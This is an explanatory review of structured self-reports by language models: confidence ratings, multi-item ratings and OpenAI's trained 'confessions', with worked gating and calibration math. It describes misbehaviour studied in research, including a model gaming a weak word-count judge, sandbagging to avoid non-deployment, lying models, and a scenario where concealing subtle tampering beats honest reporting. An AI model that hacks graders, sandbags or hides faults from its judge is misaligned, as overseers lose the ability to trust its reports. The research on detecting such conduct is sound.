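# Whether structured self-reports can make language-model deployment safer

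## What a structured self-report is and how a deployed system would use it

In research on large language models, a self-report is anything a model states about its own work, ability or behaviour when asked. A structured self-report follows a fixed format of several separate items that a researcher can score, such as a confidence from 1 to 10 or a verdict on whether the answer followed a given instruction. Such reports are of interest because language models produce fluent answers that are sometimes wrong, and software now acts on those answers in matters as serious as loan decisions and medical recommendations, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. A person could check every output, but then the system would work no faster than its reviewers. If a model's ratings dropped whenever its answer was wrong, a program could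 hold back only the doubtful answers. Researchers disagree about whether the ratings drop reliably enough for that.

### One answer and three kinds of report

Suppose a user asks a model to state in one sentence the boiling point of ethanol at sea level, in both degrees Celsius and kelvin. The model answers that ethanol boils at about 78 °C at sea level. The Celsius value is right, but the kelvin value is missing.

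The simplest report on this answer is a single number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen models 200 four-option questions, requesting a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. A pure guess should be given a 25. Researchers call such a number verbalized confidence, which is the chance of being right that a model states in words or figures, rather than one computed from its token probabilities. For the ethanol answer, the model might return 97. That is a sensible number if "correct" refers only to the chemistry and a poor one if it also includes the request for kelvin, but a program reading the 97 cannot determine which meaning applies.

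A second format asks the model for several ratings. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had models solve a task and then rate, from 1 to 10, their effort, understanding, ability and confidence, along with how pleasant the task was, how far it helped their goals and how it affected their self-esteem. On an easy question, the model might give effort 1, understanding 10, ability 10 and confidence 9, which all point the same way. The extra ratings add information only when they diverge, for instance when confidence stays at 9 but effort rises to 8. The prompt did not define terms such as self-esteem any further, so a 7 on one of these scales has no agreed unit, and its usefulness depends on what it turns out to predict.

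The third format is a checklist. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes confessions, separate reports that a model writes after its main answer. The model lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have satisfied, judges whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or hard judgement calls. In the ethanol example, the model would mark "one sentence" and "degrees Celsius" as met and "kelvin" as missed. Of the three formats, only the checklist would let a program identify what to fix.

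These reports all come after the work or along with it, but a model can also report beforehand. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for the rating first and then let the model either answer or return the single word ABSTAIN. An early report can stop a bad answer before the model writes it, which saves money and trouble. It cannot catch a slip like the missing kelvin value, because the model has not made it yet.

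Even when a model states its confidence after answering, the number can depend on whether it does so in the same response or in a second call. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) collected both numbers for the same fixed answers. One of the two models tested, DeepSeek Flash, answered 91% of the questions correctly. Its average confidence was close to 91% in the first call but only 78% in the second. The two prompts evidently measure different things, even though they look interchangeable. The study used 99 questions per model, so the sizes are rough.

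### What the system does with the report

Most proposals use the report to decide whether the system releases an answer. The operator sets a threshold, releases answers rated at or above it, and decides what happens to the rest. The system can abstain, which leaves the user without an answer. It can escalate the case to a person, which takes reviewers' time. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a clinical diagnosis that a physician examines more closely because the model's confidence is low. The system can also route the question to a stronger model or spend more computation on it, which adds to the computing bill.

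*READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies qualify AI agents for use, distinguishes abstention from escalation. An abstention such as "The evidence does not settle this" may be the correct output for a task, and a system can release it like any other output. Escalation is the separate decision to send a finished result to a reviewer.

Without a gate, the system can still show the rating to the user as a warning. Meyer and colleagues caution that people may overtrust a precise number even when the numbers are well calibrated on average. The system can also store the report for a later audit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes an audit log part of any review policy, along with a statement of what evidence reviewers see, what they may do with a case and when they must escalate it. Confessions suit auditing best. OpenAI says they are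 mainly useful for monitoring and diagnosis and do not prevent bad behaviour.

Structured self-reports make a deployment safer only if fewer harmful errors get acted on. An evaluation must also state how many answers the system withholds and how much human review it needs, because a system that answers nothing makes no errors. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model came close to this when told to reply "I don't know" whenever it was uncertain, answering only 0.2% of the questions. Human reviewers are limited in number and make mistakes, so the financial-document study counts the errors that remain after review and caps the share of cases that may go to a person. If no threshold meets every constraint, the system does not qualify to run on its own, and the operator may not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

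### A worked example, and the measures

Take 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A threshold on some rating splits them as follows.

| | Let through | Sent to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Selective accuracy is accuracy on the questions the system chose to answer. Here it is 600/700, or about 86%, against 70% with no gate. Coverage, the share of questions the system answered, is 70%. The other 300 cases go to a person, including 100 that the system would have answered correctly. If the system had picked those 300 cases at random, about 490 of the remaining 700 answers would have been right and accuracy would have stayed at 70%. The whole gain therefore comes from the rating's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

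Zong and colleagues measure that power using two fractions: the share of errors caught, here 200/300 or 67%, and the share of right answers kept, here 600/700 or 86%. The score is their sum minus one, or 0.52. A random gate would score 0 and a perfect one 1. A system that lowers its error rate merely by refusing a lot scores low on this measure.

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much a missed error costs compared with a review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, assigns a cost $c_{\text{mis}}$ to each error that gets through and a cost $c_{\text{rev}}$ to each review, based on the reviewers' time and hourly pay. In the example, the errors cost $300\,c_{\text{mis}}$ without the gate. With it, the total cost is $100\,c_{\text{mis}} + 300\,c_{\text{rev}}$ if the reviewers catch every wrong answer sent to them, so the gate saves money when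 a missed error costs more than 1.5 reviews. If reviewers overlook one wrong answer in ten, the break-even point rises to about 1.7 reviews. A wrong drug dose easily costs more than that, but a mislabelled holiday photo may not.

An operator usually starts from a target accuracy and works back to the threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does this on a validation set, a sample of questions with known answers:

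$$\tau = \min\{t : \text{accuracy of the answers with } s \ge t \text{ is at least } \alpha^*\}$$

where $s$ is the rating and $\alpha^*$ the target, 75% in that study. Taking the lowest rating that meets the target keeps coverage as high as the target allows. The target is only sure to hold on the validation sample, though. It also holds for one wording of the question: when Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same fixed answers in equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

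Selective accuracy describes a single threshold. To judge a rating across all thresholds, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

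Discrimination is how well a rating separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The 700 right and 300 wrong answers in the example form 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the only possible ratings were high and low, the right answer would have the higher rating in 120,000 pairs and the two would tie in 80,000. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.76.

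Calibration is a different property: how closely stated chances of success match actual success rates. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability on question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

so a positive gap means overconfidence. Suppose the model had stated 90% on each of the 700 answers that passed and 50% on each of the other 300. Its average confidence is 78%, its accuracy is 70%, and the gap is 8 points. A gap of zero can hide overconfidence on some questions that cancels underconfidence on others. Many studies therefore report expected calibration error as well, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the absolute gap across the bins.

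The Brier score squares each difference before averaging:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest at $p = q$, so a model gains nothing on average by stating a number above or below $q$. The score equals calibration error minus resolution plus a fixed term for the difficulty of the questions, which in the example is 0.010 − 0.058 + 0.210 = 0.162. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin is from the overall average, so it is related to discrimination.

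The difference between calibration and discrimination matters for gating because a perfectly calibrated rating can still be useless. If a model states 70% on all 1,000 answers and 700 are right, its calibration gap is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch found a similar case when they compared a small model's stated score with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. The stated score looked much better on expected calibration error, at 0.07 against 0.22 for the probe. But it took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, and its AUROC was near chance, while the probe's was about 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 on the stated score let nearly every answer through, with 82% accuracy against 80% with no gate. An operator can correct poor calibration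 afterwards, for example by reading every 0.9 as 0.7 if 70% of such answers are right, but this doesn't improve discrimination because the answers stay in the same order.

That result comes from one two-billion-parameter model tested almost entirely on reading comprehension. Larger models can do far better. On trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, although each model made fewer than ten errors.

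### From token probabilities to stated confidence

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a probability given the ones before it. Researchers first used these probabilities to estimate a model's confidence in its answer. Using them takes little extra computation, but none of them is the probability that the whole answer is correct, and many commercial providers do not reveal them.

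In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers by estimating the probability that a proposed answer is true and the probability that they know the answer. The same year Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that, for chat models trained on human feedback, asking the model to state its confidence could work better than using token probabilities. That made verbalized confidence attractive for closed models, which outsiders can often study only by asking them questions.

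The recurring complaint since then has been overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study of eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which averaged 88% confidence but answered 79% of questions correctly. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. On the hardest items in a test of life-expectancy guesses, the models stated 34% confidence when the true chance was under 10%. This is a problem for a gate because a threshold tuned on a mixture of questions will let too many errors through on the hard ones.

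Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score a guesser would get by stating 25% confidence every time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90, with stated confidence around 98 and accuracy around 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 ranged from nearly calibrated to mildly overconfident, depending on the condition.

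Some of this overconfidence comes from how the question is asked. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to spread its probability over all the possible answers instead of rating one, its Brier score on multiple-choice questions improved from 0.263 to 0.163, while its accuracy hardly changed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct, and suggests that post-training may strengthen the bias.

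Researchers draw three different lessons from this record. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that asking only about confidence is too narrow, and that ratings of effort and ability predict failure as well or better. OpenAI changes the training, rewarding the report only for its honesty, without affecting the reward for the main answer. Others are sceptical of self-reports, and the clearest support for their view comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which found that models' predictions of their own behaviour barely tracked it (a correlation of 0.04) and that answers to questions about AI agents in general predicted it no worse. If this is right, operators should give more weight to evidence from outside the report, such as measured behaviour or a probe.

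## The case for training models to report their own failures

Asking a model more questions about its work doesn't change how it was trained. If that training rewarded answers for looking good, the model's ratings of its work may look good too, whatever format the researcher asks for. OpenAI's confessions team therefore rewards the report separately, and only for its honesty. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues published results from a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then a frontier reasoning model, that they had trained this way.

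OpenAI's diagnosis starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scores well. The score has to combine correctness, helpfulness, safety, style and users' preferences, and a model can earn it in ways the developers did not want. OpenAI cites datasets that reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, and preference signals that make models too agreeable. A model can also learn to "reward hack", or earn a high score through a loophole without doing the task. Admitting to the loophole in the main answer could lower that score, so the same training also discourages the model from mentioning it.

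### How the training works

A training example for a confession runs as follows.

1. The model answers a prompt in the usual way.
2. A system message, which comes from the operator and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model writes its checklist of objectives and verdicts, which covers implicit objectives as well as explicit ones, gives a reason for each verdict and ends with any uncertainties or conflicts between instructions.
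4. A separate reward model scores only the report, on whether the list is complete, whether the verdicts are accurate and whether the uncertainties are all there.

The answer about ethanol left out the kelvin value. A report that lists "kelvin" as missed gets full credit, however poor the answer was, while one that lists it as met loses credit if the reward model detects the error.

Confession training and ordinary training use different examples, so their rewards stay separate. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI ran confession training 25% of the time. In that training, the model did the task and then reported on it, and OpenAI rewarded it only for the accuracy of the report.

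The reward model does not need advance information about whether the answer broke a rule. This is essential because developers who knew of a violation could penalise it directly and would not need a confession. The team can therefore add confession training to any task a model already trains on, without building special tests of honesty. However, a model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions.

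### Why honesty might be the easier way to score

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) answer this worry with a numerical example in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. A model faces a hard programming task that a reward model grades by running tests. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of producing a working solution, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average and a hack earns 0.5, so training pushes the model towards hacking.

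Now the system asks for a confession, and the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool. A report that denies the hack passes half the time. Let $h$ be the chance that a false report passes and $q$ the chance that an honest one does. The model earns more by being honest whenever

$$q > h$$

which here means whenever an honest report passes more than half the time. That isn't a demanding condition. The model only has to point to the lines that trick the tests, and the judge only has to look at them. Checking one fault that someone has pointed out is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. On this argument blatant cheating should be the easiest kind to confess, since the evidence for it is plainest.

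The argument depends on keeping the reward for the task separate from the reward for the report. Suppose a hack has already earned the model a task reward of 1. An honest report has a 90% chance of earning another 1, while denying the hack has an expected reward of 0.5. If admitting the hack cancelled the task reward, the model would expect 0.9 from admitting it and 1.5 from denying it. With separate rewards, the model keeps the task reward either way, so it expects 1.9 from admitting the hack and still 1.5 from denying it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of the crime.

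This approach requires honest reports to pass the judge more often than false ones, but the judge doesn't have to be impossible to fool. The team treats this requirement as a hypothesis to test.

### A judge that could not count

To test it, the team trained a model against a judge they knew to be weak. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted them. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures.

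The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them too. By the end, the model was admitting to nearly all of its failures to meet the word counts. In the chef example, the model noted in its reasoning before the answer that the counts might not be exact. It still labelled the sentences in the letter, but in its confession it marked the objective as not met and mentioned the labels.

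This is the best evidence for the incentive argument, because the same judge graded the answers and the confessions, yet they moved in opposite directions. But a wrong word count is very easy to verify once someone points it out, so $q$ was probably close to 1. The experiment also lacked a comparison run with the same task training but no reward for confessing. The team expects that confession accuracy would have stayed flat in such a run. A critic thinks it might have risen anyway, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

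### What the 4.4% refers to

OpenAI also tested the trained model on tasks unlike its training data, designed to provoke it into scheming, hacking, breaking instructions and hallucinating (confidently stating falsehoods). *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an outside summary of the research, counts twelve such evaluations. One required a script that would run in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. In eleven of the twelve, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

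The most widely repeated figure was 4.4%. Quartz reported it as how often the model fails to confess "when it actually breaks the rules", but OpenAI defines it as the probability that the model fails to comply *and* then fails to confess, averaged over the evaluations. That definition makes it a share of all runs, including the many in which the model did nothing wrong.

The results of the twelve evaluations also fit this reading better. If 4.4% were the miss rate among misbehaving runs only, averaged equally over twelve evaluations, the twelve miss rates would add up to about 53 percentage points. The evaluation in which the model confessed less than half the time would account for more than 50 points, leaving under three for the other eleven combined, so the model would have to have confessed almost every time in each of those.

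The distinction matters to an operator. If the model misbehaved in half of all runs, 4.4% of all runs means that it did not confess in about 9% of the runs where it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a tenth of all runs, the same 4.4% means that it did not confess in 44% of them.

For hallucinations the calculation is possible, because *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the share of runs with each outcome across five evaluations.

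| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not account for the rest. The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all runs, including 2.9% in which it did not confess, so it failed to confess in about 7% of the runs with a hallucination. A gate that held back every answer with a confession would have caught 93% of the hallucinations and kept 79% of the clean answers. That scores 0.72 on Zong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1.

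That is a strong result on tests where almost half the answers contained a hallucination, but ordinary traffic should contain far fewer. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers contain a hallucination and the two rates stay the same. The gate would stop 186 of the 200, along with about 2,030 clean answers, so only about one confession in twelve would be correct. The rates might well change on easier questions, because the model should be less uncertain about its answers. An operator would have to measure the rate of false confessions on its own traffic before sending every confession to reviewers.

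### What the training changed

None of these figures isolates the effect of the training, since a model might confess quite well just because it is asked. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that the trained model was much more likely to confess than the default one. But its chart compares violations the model volunteered in its main answer with violations it admitted in the confession afterwards, and that gap could come largely from asking. The team itself says that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well before any confession training.

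Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. For each evaluation they gave a separate judge a definition of the bad behaviour in question. The judge then sorted the confessions into five categories:

- the model named an objective it had failed because of the behaviour;
- it mentioned the behaviour but did not count it as a failure;
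- it said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred;
- it did not mention the behaviour;
- it denied the behaviour.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model mostly said so or left the matter out. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to name a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This helps a program that reads the verdicts, because it can act on a failed objective but can easily miss a vague doubt in a field for uncertainties.

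It is harder to tell whether the trained model is also more honest. The team found confusion and ambiguity in the failed confessions but no deliberate omissions, and they found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's failures either. So there was apparently no lying for the training to remove, and the improvement may come from more thorough reports. The team noticed that the training judge tended to rate longer confessions higher, and that false confessions rose slightly on some evaluations. Both observations fit a model that has learned to list more possible faults. An operator may not mind where the improvement comes from, but it matters to anyone who hopes the method will still work on a model that is trying to hide its failures.

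Two related experiments started with models that did lie. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, a method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The training had taught them to give wrong answers half the time before admitting the mistake. When a researcher removed this part and trained only the honest follow-ups, the benefit reportedly almost disappeared. The models had already been admitting their mistakes, so the training had nothing to correct.

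Similarly, a team at Anthropic found that honesty training on ordinary chat raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models that the researchers had explicitly trained to lie. The team also tried to create a block of output reserved for honest statements, which is close to OpenAI's idea. This did no better than making the assistant more honest in general, and the models told the same lies inside the block as outside it. Training can evidently make reports more honest if it covers cases where the model would otherwise lie. The case for a separate channel is weaker, although Anthropic's result does not rule it out and OpenAI's team remains optimistic.

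The training seemed to make confessions worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned from its materials that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. After training, more of its confessions counted as misses. Barak and colleagues read them and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

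The team accepts that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. That might be good enough for a gate, since a program can withhold an answer that the model admits is wrong. But it's a serious gap for a safety investigation, because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from a mistake. Establishing the motive generally takes an experiment, such as running the same questions without the condition about deployment and seeing whether the score goes up. A model also may not know everything that influenced its answer, and rewarding honesty can't make it reveal what it doesn't know.

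### Confessions and the chain of thought

Developers can already look for misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to this. A model is under no particular pressure to be honest in its chain of thought, which contains whatever it found useful for the task, sometimes including an open plan to cheat. The chain of thought could also become harder to read as architectures and training methods change. Confessions stayed accurate in tests where the model produced no chain of thought.

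A confessing model also has access to the internal activations behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, which a separate monitor reading the transcript lacks. This might give the model privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. The team has not yet tested this. One test would be whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

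The chain of thought has an advantage over confessions because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. A confession has a fixed structure, so a model may answer every item honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody asked about.

In a first direct comparison, the team gave an automated monitor the confession either alongside the chain of thought or in place of it. A monitor with confessions often did worse than one with the chain of thought, though the confession sometimes helped. The test did not suit confessions well, because much of it was about whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, and a model can follow a hint without breaking any instruction. A test on reward hacking would be a fairer comparison. For now, the results give an operator no reason to replace chain-of-thought monitoring with confessions.

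### When a false report is more likely to pass

The condition $q > h$ also shows that the method could break down when a fault is harder to point to than a hacked test. Critics of the method give the example of a model that has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the results look normal. If its report leaves this out and mentions only a few harmless slips, the judge might have a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the report explains the tampering, the judge might have a 5% chance of failing to follow the explanation and marking the report as inaccurate. The false report would then pass 99.9% of the time and the honest one 95%, so the reward would favour concealment.

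This stems from an older problem in alignment research, known as eliciting latent knowledge. A model can report what it knows, or it can report what a human reviewer would conclude from the visible evidence. Both strategies earn the same reward when the reviewer is right, but the second earns more when the evidence misleads the reviewer. More training examples from the same reviewer don't fix this, because the reviewer's errors all favor the second strategy and don't average out. A sufficiently capable model could therefore learn which false reports the reviewer accepts, and its confessions would look most convincing in the cases where they were least useful.

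The team replies that this strategy only works for a model that can predict its judge almost perfectly. A less certain model does better to confess, since a judge is unlikely to reject an admission backed by evidence. The team is also exploring judges that use more computation than the model they assess, and heavy penalties for omitting any tampering or judgement call.

The penalty needed to make honesty the better strategy depends heavily on the strength of the judge. By the critics' numbers, if the judge had a 0.1% chance of detecting a concealed fault, the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the ordinary reward. If the chance were 5%, almost any penalty would do. The reply is therefore convincing for faults that a stronger judge has some real chance of spotting, but much less so for the case the critics have in mind, a fault that no available judge would find.

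Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat that they understand in advance, and reward the model for reporting them. For this to work, the model would also have to be honest about opportunities that nobody planted, and a model that recognised the planted ones might be honest only about those. The team hopes that enough training could make the model confess truthfully almost by reflex, even when it knows that nobody is training it. The team concedes that such a model could still write misleading material into its own context before the confession, and doesn't yet know how to prevent this.

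These worries are about future models more than about GPT-5 Thinking, whose missed confessions seemed to come from confusion. But they limit what current tests can establish. Researchers can check confessions only against misbehaviour they have seen a model commit, and transcripts written by someone else may be a poor substitute. If a model has never done anything very harmful, good confessions about its minor faults are weak evidence that it would report a major one.

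### From a proof of concept to a deployed system

OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. That is reassuring to a researcher looking for deception, but an operator also needs to catch unintentional errors. A model that mistakes a wrong drug dose for the right one will report that the dose is correct. The incentive argument doesn't cover such errors, because it applies only to faults that the model can recognise. Confessions should therefore be most useful against shortcuts and skipped instructions, and an operator would still need another check for errors the model doesn't recognise.

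A confession comes after the answer, so the system can use it to keep a bad answer from the user only by holding the answer until the confession arrives, which adds delay and some computation. A confession can't undo an action that an agent has already taken. The system must also control who may request a confession, since a user who could fake the request might draw out information that the model was supposed to withhold.

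Developers will be tempted to use confessions to train away the faults they reveal, but the ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could lose their value this way. Penalising a model for what it admits would favour models that behave well, but also models that behave badly and don't admit it. The incentive argument depends on not penalising admissions. Developers could use confessions less directly, as bug reports on the training itself. If a model admits to exploiting a faulty grader, they can repair the grader without penalising the admission.

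*Split Personality Training* criticizes confession training for changing the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in principle make the model worse at that work. It instead proposes training an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the system switches off while the model answers and switches on for the report. The adapter therefore cannot change the main answers, but someone still has to judge whether its reports are true.

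OpenAI describes its results as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, and the team has said that confessions need more study before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has sections on sandbagging and on how well monitors can read the models' chains of thought, but none on confessions, so it is unclear whether the GPT-5.6 models had any confession training.

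## The case that self-reports say little about the model that gives them

Rewarding a model for honest reports helps only if the model has something accurate to report. A model could honestly report how often it gives in to a mistaken user and still be wrong, because it has no record of its past conversations and only a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar think current models are roughly in this position, and argue that a model's account of its own tendencies mostly describes AI assistants in general, with a bias in the model's favour.

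A statement about oneself can be true without showing any self-knowledge. Someone who says "I would be nervous before surgery" is probably right, but a stranger who predicted the same about them would probably be right too. To find out whether people know something particular about themselves, we have to compare their predictions with a stranger's. Blandfort and Pawar make that comparison for language models.

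### How the test works

One of their evaluations measures sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. They asked each model 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects, and after each answer a simulated user insisted that a different option was right. A model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then gave up.

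Next they asked the model to predict these rates by estimating in how many of 100 similar situations it would change its answer. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means the two are unrelated. A model that understates every rate by ten points can therefore still score 1. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting 0% for every subject.

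Blandfort and Pawar used controls that leave out the model's answers about itself. They asked the same model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also used other models' answers about themselves to predict the tested model's behavior. As a last control, they averaged the other models' measured rates without asking any model a question.

The full study covers nine evaluations, including demographic bias, factual knowledge, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking policy. Its twelve model entries are six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three entered both with and without reasoning. The researchers compared fifteen prediction methods. They tuned the prompts on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the rest. The correlations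 below are averages over all models and evaluations.

| Whose answers, and about whom | From a description of the situation | From the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The other models' measured behaviour did better than any of these, at 0.53.

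A model predicts its own behaviour better when it sees the exact questions, but its answers about AI agents in general then predict that behaviour just as well (0.28, against 0.24 for answers about itself). That gap is too small to show that the generic question is better. The sceptical case doesn't depend on it, because models that knew their own tendencies should have predicted better when asked about themselves. The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, since averaging several models' predictions cancels some of their individual noise. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers fitted that model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

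Giving a model its own track record did not reveal any special insight either. After seeing its measured rates for some situations, a model scored 0.19 at predicting its remaining rates. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record as an outside analyst, scored 0.28. The analyst might be better at reading data, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

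### How much there was to know

A low correlation could also mean that there was little to predict, for example because measured rates are noisy. A model that gives up 30% of its correct answers in the long run might easily give up 20% or 40% in a sample of 20, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this shortfall by simulating repeated measurements and calculating how well they agree. The square root of that agreement is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor. They dropped cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the typical remaining case, a model given the exact questions reached 27% of its ceiling, so noise accounts for only part of the poor result.

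The other possibility is that models all behave alike, which would leave a model nothing distinctive to know about itself. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and let $c$ be the noise ceiling. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

If the other models predict a model's rates at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. This share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have quirks it could never report.

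The share of reliable variation specific to the model was about 0.04 for factual knowledge and 0.10 for reward hacking, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. A failure of self-knowledge is weak evidence in the first two cases because models differ so little there. The airline evaluation avoids that problem, but it had only seven test conditions and showed the model only the opening of a long conversation. Demographic bias is a better test, since about three quarters of its reliable variation was specific to the model. Direct self-reports scored −0.11 there. When the exact questions were shown, asking a model about itself gave no advantage over asking about AI agents in general, and both scored 0.26.

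Not all self-reports are entirely generic. After the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, direct self-reports added nothing they could detect, but answers based on the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with what was left (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Demographic bias and sycophancy contributed most of this signal, which might reflect self-knowledge or a closer reading of the questions. Larger models didn't clearly do better. On four evaluations that allow the comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', but the interval (−0.12 to 0.17) doesn't rule out a real improvement.

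### The flattering bias

Models consistently make more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, which a general reluctance to state high numbers would not explain.

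Some of the bias may come from the wording of the question. A model asked "would you" tends to state a policy ("I would not") and so answers 0. When the researchers changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%. Describing the bad behaviour explicitly could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% once the prompt said that the behaviour meant picking the wrong answer for points.

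A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. For reward hacking, direct self-reports were 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points for direct self-reports and 27 for the general question. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question where asking is unavoidable. It removes most of the bias towards predicting good behaviour, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. They added the comparison between the two questions after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

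When an operator uses self-reports as a gate, a steady bias is less of a problem than identical answers to every question, because the operator can adjust the threshold to allow for the bias.

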